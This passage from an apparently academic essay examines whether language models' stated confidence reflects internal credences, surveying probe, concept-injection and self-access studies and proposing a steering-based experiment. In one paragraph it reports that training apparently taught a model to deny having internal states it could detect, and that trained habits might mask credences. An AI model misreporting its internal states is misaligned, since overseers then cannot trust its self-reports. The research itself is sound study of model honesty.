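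A test with more than two options can reveal errors that a two-option test misses. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, requested one at a time, added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, because each was slightly too high.

Researchers can run similar checks on activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models to classify statements as true, false or neither. They compared the readings for two separate statements with the reading for a conditional that joined them ("Given x, P"). The readings were rarely fully coherent, but the median adjustments needed to make them so were small, from 0.015 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the probes for conditionals on labels that follow a logical rule, so some of this coherence may come from the probes.

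Dies and colleagues also measured how well a belief holds up when combined with other statements that the model accepts or leaves open. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the more fragile ones changed more when repeatedly challenged in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. This result links an internal measurement to the model's behaviour, which a test of coherence alone can't do.

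A model's stated confidence can obey the probability axioms without reflecting a credence, since a spreadsheet of past frequencies obeys them too. Large violations that remain after averaging over repeated samples are evidence against reading the stated numbers directly as credences, although people's degrees of belief aren't perfectly coherent either.

### Planting a state and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put known states into models and tested whether the models could report them. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept such as dust by taking the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept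 in about 20% of trials. None of the production models tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Injecting a concept might make the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. A study of confidence needs a similar control, because steering might raise every number the model writes.

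Lindsey required a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to depend on it internally, rather than through the model reading its own earlier text and inferring the state. These three conditions also apply to stated confidence. Lindsey's fourth condition, for which he offered only indirect evidence, was that the model represent the state *as* its own. Stated confidence can track a credence without meeting that condition. Someone asked how sure they are that Fincher directed Fight Club may just think about the film and say how likely it seems, without examining their own mind.

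Other researchers have disputed what the injection experiments show. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but nobody changed its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. They still couldn't tell prompted concepts from injected ones when the prompt offered "textual manipulation" as a third option. The models may have detected that something was odd, but not specifically that their activations had changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can notice an anomaly without reliably identifying its content.

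Researchers should push the candidate state in both directions, because any disturbance might make a model less confident, but a general disturbance is unlikely to make it *more* confident.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. Early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having such states. A trained habit of writing "95%" could hide a credence in the same way, so if an intervention failed to change the stated number, that wouldn't prove the credence is absent.

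In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The model answered with a digit from a freshly shuffled list, so a bias towards words related to the concept couldn't produce the right answer. Researchers studying confidence could likewise steer the model while it processes the answer and stop steering before they ask how sure it is.

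Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9, and took readings from probes for the same states before and after each request. The request shifted the probe readings by about 3 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much. The ratings were weakly related to the readings from before the request. Researchers should therefore read a confidence probe before asking the model for a number, because a later reading may reflect the number the model is about to write.

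Martorell and Bianchi studied emotions, not confidence. Steering along their probes usually moved the ratings as expected, but a rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, and with four probes, chance alone would give 8. The expected movement therefore doesn't establish that the ratings measured the named states, so a causal test should compare several internal states.

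### What an outside observer could tell

People usually know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer has no such advantage, because anyone else in the room could read it too.

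Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. Temperature is an unusually hard case because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can get information about it only from the text. A credence would be inside the network, so this failure is only weak evidence about confidence.

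Comparisons of how well models predict correctness are more relevant. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, after training, predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such comparisons can miss private information. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an observer can use its own chance of success to estimate another model's. When one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. An observer test should therefore report results separately for questions that only one of the models gets right.

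Singh and colleagues found another way in which public information can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the initial representations of the input words predicted these labels as well or better.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger models. Models may therefore have some private information about themselves, but this doesn't show that they use it when they state their confidence.

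### A combined study

One study could apply all five tests to the same open-weight model, provided that the model's stated confidence varies between questions. A second model of similar ability would serve as the observer. Suppose the researchers collect 1,000 short factual questions. They use 600 to fit probes and train the observer, and keep 400 for testing. Half of the test questions cover subjects that don't appear among the 600.

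1. *Fix the answers.* The model answers each question once by greedy decoding. Every later prompt shows the same answer in the same position.
2. *Collect reports.* The researchers ask for confidence in five ways, ten times each, at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The five ways are a percentage, a 0–20 scale, five phrases, the number of such answers out of 50 that would be right, and the chance that the answer is *wrong*. This takes 50,000 short replies.
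3. *Collect choices.* In separate calls that don't mention confidence, the model decides whether to submit the answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses ⅓, 1, 3, 9 or 19, for thresholds from 25% to 95%. Ten choices at each penalty give an estimate of the credence without using any stated number.
4. *Find a candidate state.* The researchers train a probe to predict this estimate from the activation just after the answer. They check that its readings are coherent for claims and denials and that it works on the new subjects.
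5. *Change the state.* On 200 test questions with room for confidence to rise or fall, they shift the activation so that the probe's reading moves by −30, −15, +15 or +30 points. They stop steering before asking for a report or a choice, and then repeat steps 2 and 3.
6. *Make a matched change.* They shift the activation equally far in a direction that reflects how famous the subject is, adjusted so that the probe's reading stays the same. They also use several random directions of the same length.
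7. *Ask the observer.* The second model sees the same questions and answers, and learns from the 600 questions to predict the estimate from step 3. The researchers fit a simple correction to the first model's average stated confidence on the same 600, so that both have the same help.

A steering direction might raise stated confidence only by making the model give higher numbers. Asking the model for the chance that the answer is wrong tests for this, because that number should fall if steering raises the model's credence in the answer.

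The study is large enough to measure a modest effect. If replies have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, then with 50 replies before steering and 50 after, the estimated change for one question has a standard error of about 1 point. If the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points. Differences between wordings largely cancel out because each wording appears equally often before and after steering.

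Researchers testing a reasoning model should collect several reasoning traces per question and treat each finished trace as a separate case. Otherwise they could mistake a difference in credence between traces for noise in how the model reports a single credence.

### Results for and against tracking

The researchers should register their criteria before collecting data. The exact cut-offs below are matters of judgement, and results between them would be inconclusive.

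| Measure | Counts for tracking | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability ratio of single replies | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Correlation between average reports under different wordings | Above 0.6 | Below 0.3 |
| Change in average report for a 30-point change in the state | At least 9 points, in both directions | Under 3 points, or no more than the matched change produces |
| Correlation with the credence estimated from choices | At least 0.05 higher than the observer's | No higher than the observer's (weak evidence) |
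| Effect of steering on new subjects | At least two-thirds as large | Close to zero |

A low repeatability ratio would show that single replies are poor evidence of the candidate state, but the average of many replies could still track it. If the first two results were good but steering had no effect, the stated confidence would be a stable measure of something else, or the researchers might have steered in the wrong place.

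Whether the model chooses to answer or abstain helps to identify what the steered state represents. If steering changes the model's stated confidence but not its choices, the state affects how sure the model sounds but doesn't guide its choices as a credence would. If steering makes the model abstain more at every penalty for wrong answers, the state probably represents caution. The best evidence for a credence would be a change in stated confidence together with a change in choices at the penalties where the new credence crosses the threshold for answering.

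The estimate from choices assumes that the model tries to score points, so the researchers should first check that it abstains more as the penalty rises. A positive result would apply only to the model tested, so they would need to repeat the study after any further training.

### How much evidence is enough?

A library that uses a language model to answer readers' questions may want a librarian to check the least reliable fifth of the answers. For this, stated confidence only has to rank right answers above wrong ones on the questions readers ask, under the prompt the library uses. The library could test that ranking by marking a few hundred answers, and would need to test it again if the model, the prompt or the kind of question changed. It would not need to establish whether stated confidence tracks a credence.

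Ignoring a model's stated confidence might give better estimates of whether its answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a separate model trained to predict correctness outperformed the other methods tested on answers from Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.02. The predictor's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answers itself.

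Calling a model honest about its confidence also requires causal evidence that the number depends on the model's own state. Attributing a credence requires the most evidence, because the state must be reasonably coherent, work across subjects and guide choices as a degree of belief would. A functionalist could accept such a state as a credence. Someone who agrees with Hofweber and colleagues that belief also depends on the function training has given the state would want evidence of that function too, which none of the five tests provides.
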